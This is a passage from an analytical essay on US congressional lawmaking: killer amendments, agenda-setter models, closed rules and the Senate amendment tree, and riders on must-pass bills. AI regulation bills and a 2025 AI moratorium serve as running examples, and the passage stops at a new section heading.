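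The 1977 case is much weaker. The defense increase drove away liberals, but Republicans were unlikely to vote for a Democratic budget anyway, and other amendments had made the deficit worse. One clause probably does not account for a defeat by 236 votes. The 1982 case does not meet the usual definition. The House was choosing among rival budgets, and Mary Rose Oakar, an Ohio Democrat, amended the Republican one, which then lost. As Finocchiaro and Jenkins acknowledge, her amendment could not have killed the underlying bill directly, although it may have deprived Republicans of a victory that many observers expected.

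A strict count would therefore be three bills in half a century, and a generous count would be five, which is under 4% of the 134 defeats.

The method is also partly circular. Finocchiaro and Jenkins kept the cases that resembled earlier killer amendments, so those cases are not independent evidence that killer amendments need a salient, simple subject. They also left out amendments that pass when both extremes vote against the middle, partly because the classic kind seemed easier to study, so their count would miss any bills killed that way.

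Their comparison of how well the map predicts the two votes has another problem. They think killer amendments succeed because members are afraid to vote strategically. But if nearly everyone votes sincerely, the map should predict the amendment vote well, and a true killer amendment could fail the test. The 1983 abortion amendment did fail it, since the map correctly predicted 73.9% of votes on the amendment and 71.0% on the bill. They sensibly kept the case because of its other features.

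### Killings that leave no recorded vote

Finocchiaro and Jenkins could find a killer amendment only if members had offered it and voted on it. They call this a selection effect. Suppose the sponsors of a bill on testing AI models learn that a popular age-verification amendment would pass on the floor and drive away 30 of the bill's supporters. They may never ask for floor time, or they may persuade the amendment's sponsor to drop it in exchange for something else. In both cases the threat changes the outcome without producing a vote that the study could count.

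Another gap is committees, where a divisive change during markup can persuade the chair to shelve a bill. Leaders can also withdraw a bill after a damaging amendment but before the final vote, or the bill can pass the House with the amendment in it and die in the Senate. Finocchiaro and Jenkins suggest studying the Senate next, because its leaders have less control over amendments. They also suggest studying the House minority's motion to send a bill back to committee, which at the time could carry instructions that amounted to an amendment.

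These gaps could all make the published counts too low, but the missing vote on the original bill can make them too high, because a bill that never had a majority may appear to have been killed by an amendment. Without the whip counts, Riker's critics might well have won the argument over the Powell amendment.

Nobody knows how many bills have died because leaders feared a wrecking amendment and kept them off the floor. Wrecking amendments rarely succeed on the floor. This may be because the threat is weak or because leaders only bring up bills they think are safe from it, and the recorded votes fit both explanations.

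### From recorded votes to today's Congress

Nobody appears to have repeated Finocchiaro and Jenkins's count for the years since 2004. Their likely cases all predate the mid-1980s, when majority leaders began to tighten their control over amendments in the House. *Legislating Under Restrictive Rules in the United States House of Representatives* (McKissick 2024) calls the modern House a "hollow chamber" whose ordinary members have lost the power to amend. Successful killer amendments on the House floor are therefore probably even rarer now.

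But leaders do not always shut the minority out. *Toward a theory of minority-party influence in the U.S. Congress* (Jenkins, Monroe and Provins, 2023) treats a whip count by the majority party as a sign that its leaders might need minority votes. On bills with a whip count, the House was more likely to vote on amendments that most of the minority party supported. More of these amendments failed, but more also passed although most of the majority party opposed them.

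One example is a 2003 bill on Head Start, a preschool program for poor children. Republican leaders allowed votes on two Democratic amendments, each aimed at one of the bill's most controversial parts. Both failed, 199–231 and 200–229, and the bill passed 217–216. An amendment that lost the bill even one supporter could have defeated it.

So leaders may allow more amendments when a bill's majority is thinnest, which is when a killer amendment would be most dangerous. Jenkins and colleagues show only a correlation, though, and closely contested bills may attract more amendments of every kind. Leaders can presumably also allow only the amendments they expect to defeat.

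Private negotiation is harder to study. Leaders now write most large bills this way, and the contents are largely settled before a bill reaches the floor. *Committee Power and Amendment Rights in the U.S. House* (Finocchiaro and Marshall, 2004) argues that important choices about a committee's power come after it has received a bill. A clause can still divide a majority during these negotiations. If leaders notice in time, they drop it, and outsiders see an ordinary edit. If they miss it, or if part of the majority insists on keeping it, the talks may collapse, and the bill then looks as though it never had enough support.

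The low counts are good evidence that House floor amendments seldom defeat bills that reach a final vote, but they are a poor measure of how often a divisive clause keeps a bill from becoming law. An AI bill whose backers disagree about preemption could fail without any amendment reaching the floor, and no study of recorded votes would include it.

Records of private negotiations sometimes become public. Evans drew most of his whip counts from nearly 500 file folders, largely the papers of former party leaders. But the counts on the 1956 school bill did not enter the debate until 47 years after the vote.

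## Who controls which proposals reach a vote

Political scientists use the term "agenda setter" for a person or body that decides which proposals come to a vote. An agenda setter can stop a wrecking amendment or a popular bill by keeping it from a vote. How much an agenda setter can get out of this power depends a great deal on the reversion point, which is what happens if members reject the proposal in front of them.

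### A single take-it-or-leave-it proposal

The standard model of agenda control comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which is mainly about local referendums. For example, a school superintendent proposes a budget, and residents can vote yes or no but cannot propose a smaller one. If they vote no, the law sets the budget, perhaps at last year's level or at zero.

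The same reasoning applies in a legislature. In a simple example, AI regulation is on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest rules anyone wants), and each legislator prefers whichever policy is closer to their own position. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on the stricter side as on the laxer side, is at 50, and the setter is at 90.

If rejection leaves policy at 20, which is 30 points from the median legislator's ideal of 50, the median will accept anything from 20 to 80. The setter proposes 80, and it passes because everyone stricter than the median votes for it too. If rejection leaves policy at 0, the median would accept anything up to 100, so the setter proposes its own ideal, 90.

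| Policy if the proposal fails | What the median accepts | What the setter gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 50 | Only 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 (no change) |

A setter who wants strict rules does worse as existing rules get stricter, up to the midpoint, because the median voter will accept a stricter proposal when the current law is weaker. The same logic applies in reverse to a setter at 10, who wants few rules. If rejecting the proposal would leave policy at 80, that setter can get 20.

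Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because the officials can then no longer threaten them with having no service at all. They also doubted a proposal before Congress in the 1970s to make federal programs justify their budgets from zero every five years. It was meant to cut spending, but an agency whose work Congress could not bear to lose might end up with a larger budget. An AI law with an expiry date could similarly strengthen whoever drafts the renewal.

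The model assumes a single vote, with no amendments and no vote trading. It also assumes that the setter knows exactly what everyone wants, that everyone votes, and that the setter cannot change the reversion point. The legislative version adds the assumption that members dislike a policy that is too strict for them as much as one that is too lax by the same amount. Without this assumption, the setter may have to satisfy someone other than the median member. In Romer and Rosenthal's example of three voters and a replacement bridge, the decisive voter changes several times as the old bridge gets better. Rosenthal later acknowledged in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

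Ordinary uncertainty about a few votes can remove a good part of the setter's advantage. Suppose the setter suspects that the median is at 45 rather than 50. With a reversion point of 20, the strictest proposal that could then pass is 70. If the setter proposed 80 and lost, policy would stay at 20, which is 70 points from what the setter wants. A setter who minds every point equally should therefore propose 80 only if at least five-sixths sure that the median is at 50.

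The assumption about the reversion point is also doubtful for AI. If Congress does nothing, state AI laws stay in force unless the Justice Department's task force defeats them in court. If the task force succeeds, inaction becomes a worse result for people who want regulation, and they should be willing to accept a weaker federal bill.

### Several votes on several issues

On a single scale, no other policy can beat 50 in a majority vote. Decisions that involve two issues usually have no unbeatable policy, and an agenda setter who can call several votes in a row may be able to move policy much further.

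Suppose one scale measures how strict the testing rules for AI models are, and another measures preemption, or how much state law the bill overrides. Bloc A wants 40 on testing and 40 on preemption, B wants 60 and 40, and C wants 50 and 60. The blocs are equal in size, so any two make a majority. Policy starts at 50 and 45, and the setter calls three votes, each between a new proposal and the winner of the last vote. The table shows how far each policy is from what each bloc wants, so lower numbers are better.

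| Policy (testing, preemption) | A | B | C | Blocs that prefer it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (50, 45) | 11.2 | 11.2 | 15.0 | |
| First proposal (50, 36) | 10.8 | 10.8 | 24.0 | A and B |
| Second proposal (68, 46) | 28.6 | 10.0 | 22.8 | B and C |
| Third proposal (30, 65) | 26.9 | 39.1 | 20.6 | A and C |

Each proposal wins by two blocs to one. But all three blocs like the final policy less than the one they started with.

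Richard McKelvey published a theorem on sequences of majority votes in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) proved that when a decision involves several issues, a chain of majority votes generally connects almost any policy to almost any other. The chain can end at a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative. The proof makes few assumptions about members' preferences, mainly that they change smoothly and that no two members have identical preferences over any stretch of policies.

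This is why the order of votes and the power to end voting matter so much. In the example, the setter has to find proposals that win by slim margins and then refuse a fourth vote, because a motion to return to the starting policy would pass unanimously. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that moving policy toward the center of members' preferences is much easier than moving it away. They expect plausible sequences of votes to end somewhere in the middle.

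Members who think ahead can also protect themselves. If A and B foresaw the result and voted down the first proposal, the other two proposals would lose to the starting policy, and the policy would not change.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) disputes the conventional view that such foresight is enough to restrain a setter. In its model, the setter writes each proposal after seeing how the last vote went, instead of following a fixed list. The setter then gets exactly what they want in every equilibrium, wherever policy starts and however far ahead the voters think. This result depends on a condition on preferences that holds in many settings with several issues or with money to divide. The condition cannot hold on the single scale above, because no majority would vote to move policy away from 50. The model's setter is also more powerful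 than any congressional leader, who has limited floor time and needs the agreement of a second chamber.

### Keeping bills off the floor

Congressional leaders can often get what they want by keeping a proposal from reaching a vote, so they seldom need elaborate sequences of votes. This power is called negative agenda control, and it is the core of the theory in Cox and McCubbins's *Setting the Agenda*.

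Suppose the House median is still at 50 and the median member of the majority party is at 30. Members amend any bill that reaches the floor to 50 and pass it, so the party's leaders schedule a bill only if most of their party would prefer 50 to current law. If current law is at 80, most would, and the leaders schedule the bill. If current law is at 20, the party's median member is 10 points from current law and 20 points from 50, so the leaders keep the bill off the floor. In this example they would block a change to any law between 10 and 50. Below 10, the rules are so lax that most of the majority party would rather have 50.

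If the same choice is repeated over hundreds of laws, each bill that passes ends up exactly where the median member wants it, and nobody has to pressure members into voting against their own views. Yet almost all the changes move policy in the majority party's direction, because bills that would move it the other way never reach a vote.

Cox and McCubbins mention several ways to block a bill. A committee chair can refuse to hold hearings, the committee can decline to send the bill on, the Rules Committee can refuse it a special rule, or the Speaker can delay it. A House majority can in principle overrule any of these decisions, but they argue that doing so usually takes too much time and trouble to be a real threat.

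They also explain why members would put up with this. Every bill needs floor time, and there isn't enough for all of them. Members of the party that controls floor time get better access to it than the minority does, and the party can protect its reputation by avoiding votes that would split it. In return, its leaders are expected not to push bills that most of the party opposes. A divided party benefits mostly from blocking bills, while a united one gives its leaders more power to pass new laws.

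The usual evidence for this theory is the majority roll rate. A majority roll is a vote in which a measure passes although most of the majority party opposes it. If leaders control the agenda, such votes should be very rare on final passage. In the House, Jenkins and colleagues found a rate at or very near zero in every Congress from 1953 to 2016. The rate can be higher in other legislatures. Republicans have controlled both chambers in Texas for more than two decades, but Shor and Kistner found that about one in 20 recorded floor votes there was a majority roll, in which a few Republicans joined the Democrats.

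### Krehbiel's objection

Keith Krehbiel, one of the critics of the Powell amendment story, thinks this evidence is much weaker than it seems. His *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007) presents a model in which members vote on their own preferences, with some randomness, and parties have no influence. Judged against this baseline, roll rates overstate how much parties matter and exaggerate the majority's power compared with the minority's. Data from the House were consistent with the model.

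The majority party will tend to lose fewer votes than the minority party even if its leaders do nothing, because it has more members. Suppose it has 55 of 100 seats. A bill that 28 of its members oppose can get at most 27 votes from that party, so the bill needs at least 24 of the minority party's 45 members to reach 51. But 51 members of the majority party can pass a bill that all 45 members of the minority party oppose.

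According to Jenkins and colleagues, Krehbiel's own explanation is that policy depends on a few members whose votes are pivotal. In the House, that is the median member. To become law over determined opposition, a bill also needs the senator whose vote ends a filibuster, or the member whose vote overrides a veto. In his account, parties matter little because their efforts to influence members roughly cancel out.

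In a hypothetical Senate, 100 senators are spread evenly from 1 to 100 on the AI scale, and current law is at 20. Making the rules stricter takes 60 votes, so supporters need the senator at 41, who will accept nothing stricter than 62. A setter who needed only a simple majority could get about 80, but the 60-vote requirement lowers that to 62. If the president would veto any stricter rules, supporters need 67 votes, including that of the senator at 34, who will accept nothing above 48. These limits apply whichever party's leaders control the schedule.

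The two theories differ most clearly when the House median wants 50, the majority party wants 30 and current law is at 20. Krehbiel's theory predicts that the House moves policy to 50 and most of the majority party loses, while Cox and McCubbins's predicts that there is no vote. The near-zero roll rate fits the second theory better, but it could also mean that few laws were in the range where the theories differ, perhaps because an earlier House had already moved them. Voting records can't settle the question because they don't cover bills that never came up for a vote.

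We learn more when members force a vote that leaders have refused. They can do this with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor if a majority of the House signs it. In January 2026, a petition forced a vote on extending health insurance tax credits for three years despite the opposition of Republican leaders, and the House passed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills* (2026). Evidently, a majority had supported a bill that the leaders were keeping off the floor. The leaders' power to block therefore has limits, at least on a subject that enough members care about.

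Cox and McCubbins's theory seems to better explain which proposals get a vote in the modern House. Krehbiel's better explains which proposals can become law, because even leaders who control the House schedule need 60 votes in the Senate for most bills.

### How leaders limit amendments

Leaders who have brought a bill to the floor still have to protect its text from amendments. In the setter model, a proposal of 80 passes only because nobody can change it. If members could amend it, someone would move to replace 80 with 50, and the median member would vote for the change. A closed rule bars such amendments, which makes a House bill a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

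But the House has to adopt the closed rule by majority vote, and it's not obvious why the median member would vote to give up those 30 points. Cox and McCubbins acknowledge that their theory requires the majority party to win important procedural votes, even if it lets members vote as they like on the bills themselves. They suggest that members who defy the party on procedure risk losing promotions and help with their own bills. This seems right, since majority-party members now rarely vote against their leaders on procedure, though they may also stay loyal because they like most of the bills their leaders bring to a vote.

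Closed rules used to be unusual. Don Wolfensberger, writing in The Hill, found that 9% of special rules were closed and 44% were open in 1993–94. As of May 2024, 56% of those in the 2023–24 Congress were closed. Bloomberg Government found that in 2025 the Rules Committee allowed no amendments on about 84% of the measures it sent to the floor. Anderson defends restrictive rules as a response to reforms of the 1970s, which let far more members take part in floor debate and made the floor disorderly.

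The minority is more critical. The House Rules Committee Democrats (2025) counted more than 6,000 amendments that the committee had blocked since Mike Johnson became Speaker. By their figures, it blocked 89% of Democratic amendments, 54% of Republican ones and 64% of bipartisan ones. The Democrats have a political interest in these figures, and many of the amendments may have been duplicates or stunts. But if the count is even roughly right, the leaders also blocked many amendments from their own members, who might have split the majority just as easily as the Democrats.

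Senate leaders have no Rules Committee to do this for them, so they fill the amendment tree with their own amendments. *Historical Development of the Senate's Amendment Process* (Wallner, 2017) traces limits on the number of pending amendments to Thomas Jefferson's manual of parliamentary practice, where they were originally meant to prevent confusion. The early Senate allowed only about two amendments to be pending at once, but senators could offer more once it had dealt with those. Jefferson accepted wrecking amendments as part of the process. He wrote that changing a proposal so much that its sponsors would vote against it was "a way of getting rid of a proposition".

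According to Madonna and Kosar, in *Could the Modern Senate Manage an Open-Amendment Process?*, most accounts credit Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader for much of the late 1970s and 1980s, with inventing the modern tactic, though Byrd was not sure he had been the first. Leaders of both parties have used it since, both to pass bills unchanged and to spare their members awkward votes. One Democrat running for re-election told colleagues that hard votes would be fine if the Republicans weren't going to filibuster the bill anyway.

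The new Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, promised more amendments in 2015. Senators filed nearly 300 amendments to the first major bill, which was about the Keystone oil pipeline. The Senate considered 45 of them over ten days and adopted seven. By June, McConnell was blocking amendments to a surveillance bill, the USA Freedom Act. Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican who wanted to amend it, refused to let the Senate hold an early vote on ending debate, and several surveillance powers lapsed for a day.

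As that episode suggests, a leader who fills the tree can keep amendments out but cannot make senators pass the bill. Ending debate still takes 60 votes, and senators whose amendments the leader blocked may withhold theirs. The surest way to get an AI provision through the Senate is therefore to have it in the leader's text from the start. A senator without the leader's support usually has to get the provision onto the negotiated list of amendments.

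### Amendments that pass against the majority party's wishes

The majority party has controlled amendments much less tightly than final passage, even in the House. Jenkins and colleagues examined the 1,630 House bills from 1955 to 2002 that had at least one recorded floor vote on an amendment. On 426 of them, or 26%, the House adopted an amendment that most of the majority party opposed.

With other factors held at their averages, the estimated chance of at least one such amendment was about 40% on bills with a whip count and about 23% on bills without. Jenkins and colleagues attribute the difference to bargaining by the minority party.

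These figures call for caution because the majority Democrats were split for much of the period, and southern Democrats often voted with Republicans. An amendment that both of those groups liked could pass over the opposition of most Democrats without any bargaining by the minority party. The data also end in 2002, before closed rules, which prevent such amendments, became the norm.

Roll rates can also miss the failure of a party's original plan. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the AI moratorium from the Republicans' own bill, but this would not count as a majority roll because nearly every Republican voted for the removal.

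### Public attention to an issue

"Agenda setting" also has an older meaning, the process by which the public and officials come to take an issue seriously. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a standard work on the subject, John Kingdon argued that an issue gets its chance when people recognize a problem, someone has a workable solution ready, and the political mood is favorable, all at about the same time. These chances often pass quickly. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy usually stays stable for years and then changes in bursts, when attention shifts and people see an old issue in a new way.

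The two meanings are easy to confuse because both can explain why a bill gets no hearing. An AI testing bill might sit in committee for two years because hardly anyone outside its sponsor's office has heard of it, or because plenty of people want it and the chair knows that it would pass the House against the wishes of most of the majority party.

Inattention is a poor explanation for the fate of AI bills as a group, since members have introduced dozens of them and repeatedly fought over preemption. It may well explain what happened to a particular bill, because people can care a lot about AI without having a view on a narrower question such as how developers should report test results. Negative agenda control better explains the fate of a bill with many supporters and an active campaign. The chair had to decide whether to hold a hearing, and refusing one is the first blocking method that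 Cox and McCubbins mention.

Even then, the lack of a hearing doesn't prove that the chair thwarted a majority. Krehbiel would point out that the bill might have lost anyway, in which case skipping the hearing may only have saved time. The case against the chair is stronger if most House members have co-sponsored the bill or signed a discharge petition for it. It would also be stronger if party control changed in January 2027 and the same bill then got a prompt hearing, provided that public interest in it had stayed about the same.

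## Why provisions are attached to unrelated bills

Legislators often accept a provision they dislike because it comes with something they want more. Suppose a member gains 10 if the annual defense bill passes and loses 6 if a rider in it overrides state AI laws. The bill with the rider is still worth 4 to that member, who votes for it. The same member would vote to remove the rider if given the chance, because the bill would then be worth 10.

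Suppose 65 members of a 100-member chamber support a bill and oppose its rider, but would accept the rider to get the bill. The other 35 like both. An amendment to remove the rider would pass 65–35, and the bill would then pass unanimously. If nobody can offer that amendment, the bill passes unanimously with the rider in it, and the final vote doesn't show that 65 members opposed the rider.

So a rider that most members oppose needs protection from a separate vote. A closed rule can prevent that vote in the House, and a filled amendment tree can prevent it in the Senate. The bill carrying the rider also has to be valuable enough to members that they will accept the rider to pass it. These 65 members would accept any rider that reduced the bill's value to them by less than 10, but would vote down the whole bill over one that reduced it by 12. Sponsors look for must-pass bills because, as in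 the setter model, a proposer can put more into a proposal when the result of rejecting it is worse.

Members may still reject a defense bill in November if they think leaders might come back with a clean version. Let *q* be the chance that leaders do. If the 65 defeat the bill, each gets 10*q* on average instead of 4, so defeating it makes sense when *q* is above 40%. If the delay makes the clean bill worth only 8 to them, the threshold rises to 50%.

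A rider's sponsors have the most leverage just before a deadline, when there is no time to write another version of the bill. The Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences* compares year-end spending packages to the last train leaving the station and describes the pressure on party leaders to allow "just one more item".

Attaching a measure to a larger bill can make a president choose between accepting a measure he opposes and vetoing others he favors. Krutz (2001), in *Hitching a Ride*, gives the example of the Small Business Administration, which President Reagan wanted to abolish. In 1985–86 he promised to veto a bill that would keep it going. Congressional leaders put several more years of authority for the agency into a larger bill that included provisions Reagan favored, and he signed it.

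### Unpopular, crowded-out and traded provisions

Some riders would probably lose if Congress voted on them separately. In 1981–82, the president and House leaders wanted to fund four international development banks, but several earlier attempts had failed because the spending was unpopular in Congress. Members of the House Banking Committee argued that the funding could pass only as part of a bill that was certain to pass. Leaders put the money in that year's reconciliation bill, which became law.

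Other riders have plenty of support but cannot get time on the floor. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress, and only about 300 become law, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. For *Just How Unorthodox?*, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) interviewed ten congressional insiders, mostly staff, about how provisions get into spending packages. One described a bill for homeowners in Louisiana who had no clear title to their houses because of a nineteenth-century surveying error. Hardly anyone would vote against that bill, but a handful of senators had taken to filibustering public lands bills, so the committees in charge bundled them and looked for another bill to attach them to.

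A provision can also be one half of a trade. Suppose provision A funds AI research at rural colleges and provision B requires labels on AI-generated images:

| Members | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +10 | −4 | +6 |
| 30 | −4 | +10 | +6 |
| 40 | −4 | −4 | −8 |

Each provision would lose 30–70 by itself, but together they pass 60–40. This package also needs protection from amendments, since 70 members would vote to remove A and a different 70 would vote to remove B. If the chamber removed either one, its supporters would have no reason to vote for what was left. In the defense example, the bill would have passed easily without the rider, and the rider's backers gave up nothing to get it.

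Congressional committees make trades like this openly among themselves. A House committee aide told Reynolds and Hanson that negotiators begin with the "four corners", meaning the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the relevant committee in each chamber. Each names something they must have, often a partisan item that the others dislike. The aide called these the "tent poles" of the deal. The negotiators then add smaller items, many of them bipartisan.

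Outsiders can struggle to tell why a provision had to be attached to another bill. In 1982, Senators Robert Dole and Bob Packwood attached an airport program to a tax bill. Members disagreed about the program's direction, but as a separate bill it would also have had to get through nine committees. Norman Mineta, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, was pleased with the result: "We would otherwise have had contentious amendments offered".

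### How much law passes this way

Krutz made the first systematic study of omnibus bills, which combine measures on many subjects. To qualify, a major bill had to cover at least three of 19 broad policy areas, or ten narrower ones, and be more than one standard deviation longer than the average major bill. Of 1,180 major bills from 1949 to 1994, 242 qualified, and Congress enacted over 98% of them.

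He then used the *CQ Almanac*, an annual record of congressional business, to trace which of 3,190 bills that Congress had seriously considered between 1979 and 1994 ended up in an omnibus bill. He found 511, or 16%. Almost all of those became law, compared with 28% of the rest. This gap probably overstates how much being attached helps a bill pass, because leaders choose what to attach and tend to leave out anything that might cause the package to fail.

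Krutz also estimated which features made a bill more likely to get a ride. He expressed each effect as a change from a hypothetical 50% chance:

| Feature of the bill | Chance of a ride |
|---|---|
| Faced opposition from the president | 89% |
| Subject split among unusually many committees | 86% |
| Faced opposition in Congress | 80% |
| Sponsor in the majority party | 69% |
| Unusually prominent | 6% |

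("Unusually" here means one standard deviation above the average.) The actual average was 16%, so the figures are more useful for comparing the features than for predicting what would happen to a given bill.

Krutz's results on opposition fit the idea that leaders use large bills to get past resistance. But Krutz counted a bill as opposed in Congress if the almanac's account identified opponents, who could have been one hostile committee rather than a majority. Some of these bills may have been popular but blocked by a few people.

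The result for prominent bills matters more for AI. Krutz's explanation is that members and presidents want a proper say over large changes, so leaders who slip too many of them into packages risk losing their posts or provoking a veto. This is plausible and suggests that a sweeping AI provision would be harder to attach than a modest one. But part of the effect may come from how he measured prominence. He used the length of the almanac's coverage of each bill, and a bill that leaders fold into a package early may get less separate coverage as a result.

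*More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) used software similar to plagiarism detection to compare the text of bills that did not pass on their own with the text of enacted laws. Across two decades, about half of the bills that became law did so as "hitchhikers" inside other bills. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. Counting hitchhikers doubled the number of members with at least one legislative success, and their sponsors were much more likely to be in the minority party or to hold no leadership post.

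The count includes only complete bills from the same Congress, so it misses provisions that sponsors took from part of a bill or revived from an earlier Congress. But a hitchhiker is not always a rider, because it may be on the same subject as the bill that carries it. In earlier work, Wilkerson and other colleagues traced nursing home rules in the 2010 Affordable Care Act, a health care law where such rules belonged, to a Republican bill. The share of enacted bills that pass as riders must therefore be lower than half, though nobody seems to know by how much. The Act itself began as a seven-page House bill on an unrelated subject, mortgage help for military personnel.

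The practice has become more common. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, covers 30 years and finds that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. Another paper by Volden and Wiseman, in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series*, examines senators' bills that reached the Senate floor but never went to the House. It finds that fewer of these bills now die, because Congress increasingly enacts their language in larger packages.

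Reynolds and Hanson found 235 additions unrelated to spending in the omnibus spending laws of 2007 to 2016. Members had already introduced 94% of them in some form as separate bills. The additions had somewhat less bipartisan sponsorship than other laws, but about half had a co-sponsor from the other party. Reynolds and Hanson excluded the short policy clauses that Congress writes into spending bills to restrict the use of funds. Those clauses are often more contentious, so the study probably makes attached provisions as a whole look more consensual than they are.

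### When a rider endangers its vehicle

The 65 members who disliked the rider in the defense bill did not threaten the bill's passage, because each of them valued the bill more than they disliked the rider. A much smaller group with stronger feelings can defeat a bill. Suppose 55 of 100 members support a spending bill, and each of them gains 10 from it. A rider that reduces that gain by 6 for 50 of the supporters loses no votes, because each of them still gains 4. But if a rider reduces it by 15 for just six supporters, and everyone else is indifferent to the rider, those six switch sides and the bill fails 49–51.

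The size of the original majority matters too. A bill with 75 supporters could lose the same six and still pass 69–31. The rider might also win new votes, and in the closer case two converts would be enough to save the bill.

Most important bills need several coalitions at once. A former Senate aide described the leaders' task to Reynolds and Hanson as getting 218 votes in the House, 60 in the Senate and one presidential signature. If the majority party has 53 senators, it needs seven from the other party to end debate. A rider that all 53 like but those seven cannot accept will stop the bill, even if most members of both chambers would vote for the whole package. House Republicans faced a version of this problem in the 2010s, when they could not pass spending bills with their own votes and had to rely on Democrats.

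A rider is safer on a must-pass bill, because members have more to lose by voting no. The rider can still fail, because each side may expect the other to back down as the deadline approaches. Each side can accuse the other of holding the bill hostage.

### Why most riders disappear without a vote

Leaders usually find out about these dangers before the bill reaches the floor. In the process Reynolds and Hanson describe, the committee responsible for a provision's subject nearly always has to approve it, and then the four corners have to agree. Any one of them can veto it, which gives the minority party more power over riders than over most legislation. Party leaders make the final choice. They look for provisions that add votes, and one former aide said the ones that got in "almost always" did.

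Leaders also have many other provisions to choose from. A Republican aide said the list of possible additions "could be endless", so leaders can drop a risky provision and add a safer one. If they fight for the risky one, they could lose the spending bill.

The sponsor often has good reasons to give in too. A heavy defeat on the floor would show how little support the provision had and make leaders less willing to try it again. A sponsor who withdraws it quietly can wait for another bill to attach it to, and may get a promise of a hearing or a smaller provision in return. A sponsor who wants the current bill to pass also has reason to drop a rider that puts it at risk.

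Most defeated riders never get a roll-call vote, because leaders reject them or sponsors withdraw them first. Reynolds and Hanson could identify the provisions that got into spending laws, but there was no master list of those that leaders had considered and rejected, so nobody can calculate how often riders succeed. Omnibus bills almost always pass partly because leaders have already removed much of what might have defeated them. The AI moratorium was unusual in getting a separate vote, and it lost 99–1, the kind of defeat that sponsors normally avoid by withdrawing a provision.

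### Whether legislating by rider is legitimate

Critics of riders usually argue that members cannot vote on the parts of a package separately, that voters cannot tell whom to hold responsible, and that the provisions get too little scrutiny. They conclude that the resulting laws lack the consent that a vote in Congress is supposed to express.

The first premise is true of most packages by the time they reach a final vote. Defenders answer that compromise often depends on it. In the trade between research money and image labels, separate votes would have defeated a deal that 60 members wanted. This is a good argument for real trades, but it doesn't justify the rider in the defense bill, whose backers conceded nothing. It also doesn't show that a trade is good for everyone. If A and B had each left the other 40 members worse off by 5 instead of 4, those members would have lost 400 in total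 while the 60 gained 360, and the package would still have passed.

Leaders can also allow separate votes on parts of a package. Meinke describes "bifurcated" House rules, which let members take positions on separate issues before the leadership sends the Senate a single package. A rider that most members opposed would presumably lose such a vote, so when leaders don't hold one, it is often by choice rather than necessity.

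Krutz acknowledges that large bills make it harder for constituents to see where a member stands. Members can defend their vote by citing the parts that are popular at home, and challengers can attack the unpopular parts. Kellogg (2026), in *Frankenstein's bills*, argues that legislators deliberately take advantage of this. Voters notice a bill's title and main provisions, so interest groups can get what they want in the rest.

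Defenders reply that party leaders assemble the package and can answer for the whole of it. Voters do sometimes punish legislators for their votes on packages. Marjorie Margolies-Mezvinsky, a Pennsylvania Democrat who had promised to oppose tax increases, cast a deciding vote for the 1993 budget bill, which passed the House 218–216. Her opponent attacked her for it, and she lost her seat. But taxes were a central part of that bill, and a voter would be much less likely to notice a rider on page 900. The defense is weaker still for spending packages that leaders of both parties have approved, because voting out the majority party would reward the other party, which also agreed to the deal.

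Critics of riders may overestimate how much voters know about ordinary bills. Simas and colleagues, writing in the Center for Effective Lawmaking series, note that constituents have little idea how effective their own representative is. Riders probably reduce accountability, but accountability is already low without them.

There is strong evidence that these provisions receive little formal scrutiny. Reynolds and Hanson found that provisions added to spending packages had gone through fewer hearings and committee votes than important laws from the same period. In *Tricameral Legislating*, Grossman (2006) found that conference committees were increasingly adding provisions that neither chamber had passed. Senators sometimes have little chance even to read the final bill. When asked what was in a 1998 spending package, Senator Robert Byrd answered, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity".

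Committee staff told Reynolds and Hanson that they examine these provisions carefully in private, and that public proceedings are important for creating a record but not necessary for serious deliberation. The staff have a reason to be careful, since a mistake would embarrass the committee's chair. But they are describing their own work, and private checks give outsiders no chance to object. The checks probably work well for a change in land ownership, where staff can consult a map and call the agency. They seem much less adequate for a clause overriding state AI laws, because its effects depend on how courts would apply it to many different statutes.

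The most practical defense of riders is that separate bills stall. Krutz concludes that omnibus bills help Congress get more done and are worth some loss of deliberation. The strength of this defense depends on why a bill stalled. If two senators are blocking a land correction that nearly everyone supports, a rider gives the majority what it wants. But a rider can also carry a bill that stalled because most members oppose it, which bypasses the consent that critics worry about.

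A general ban on riders would also need a workable definition of an unrelated provision. Most state constitutions limit a bill to a single subject, but *The Single Subject Rule*, an article in the Albany Law Review, finds that courts have never agreed on what counts as a single subject.

Krutz himself would keep very major changes out of omnibus bills, because they deserve full debate. The AI moratorium would surely have counted as a very major change. A rider on that scale would be easier to defend if Congress had first debated it as a separate bill and a majority had clearly supported it.

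## The AI moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

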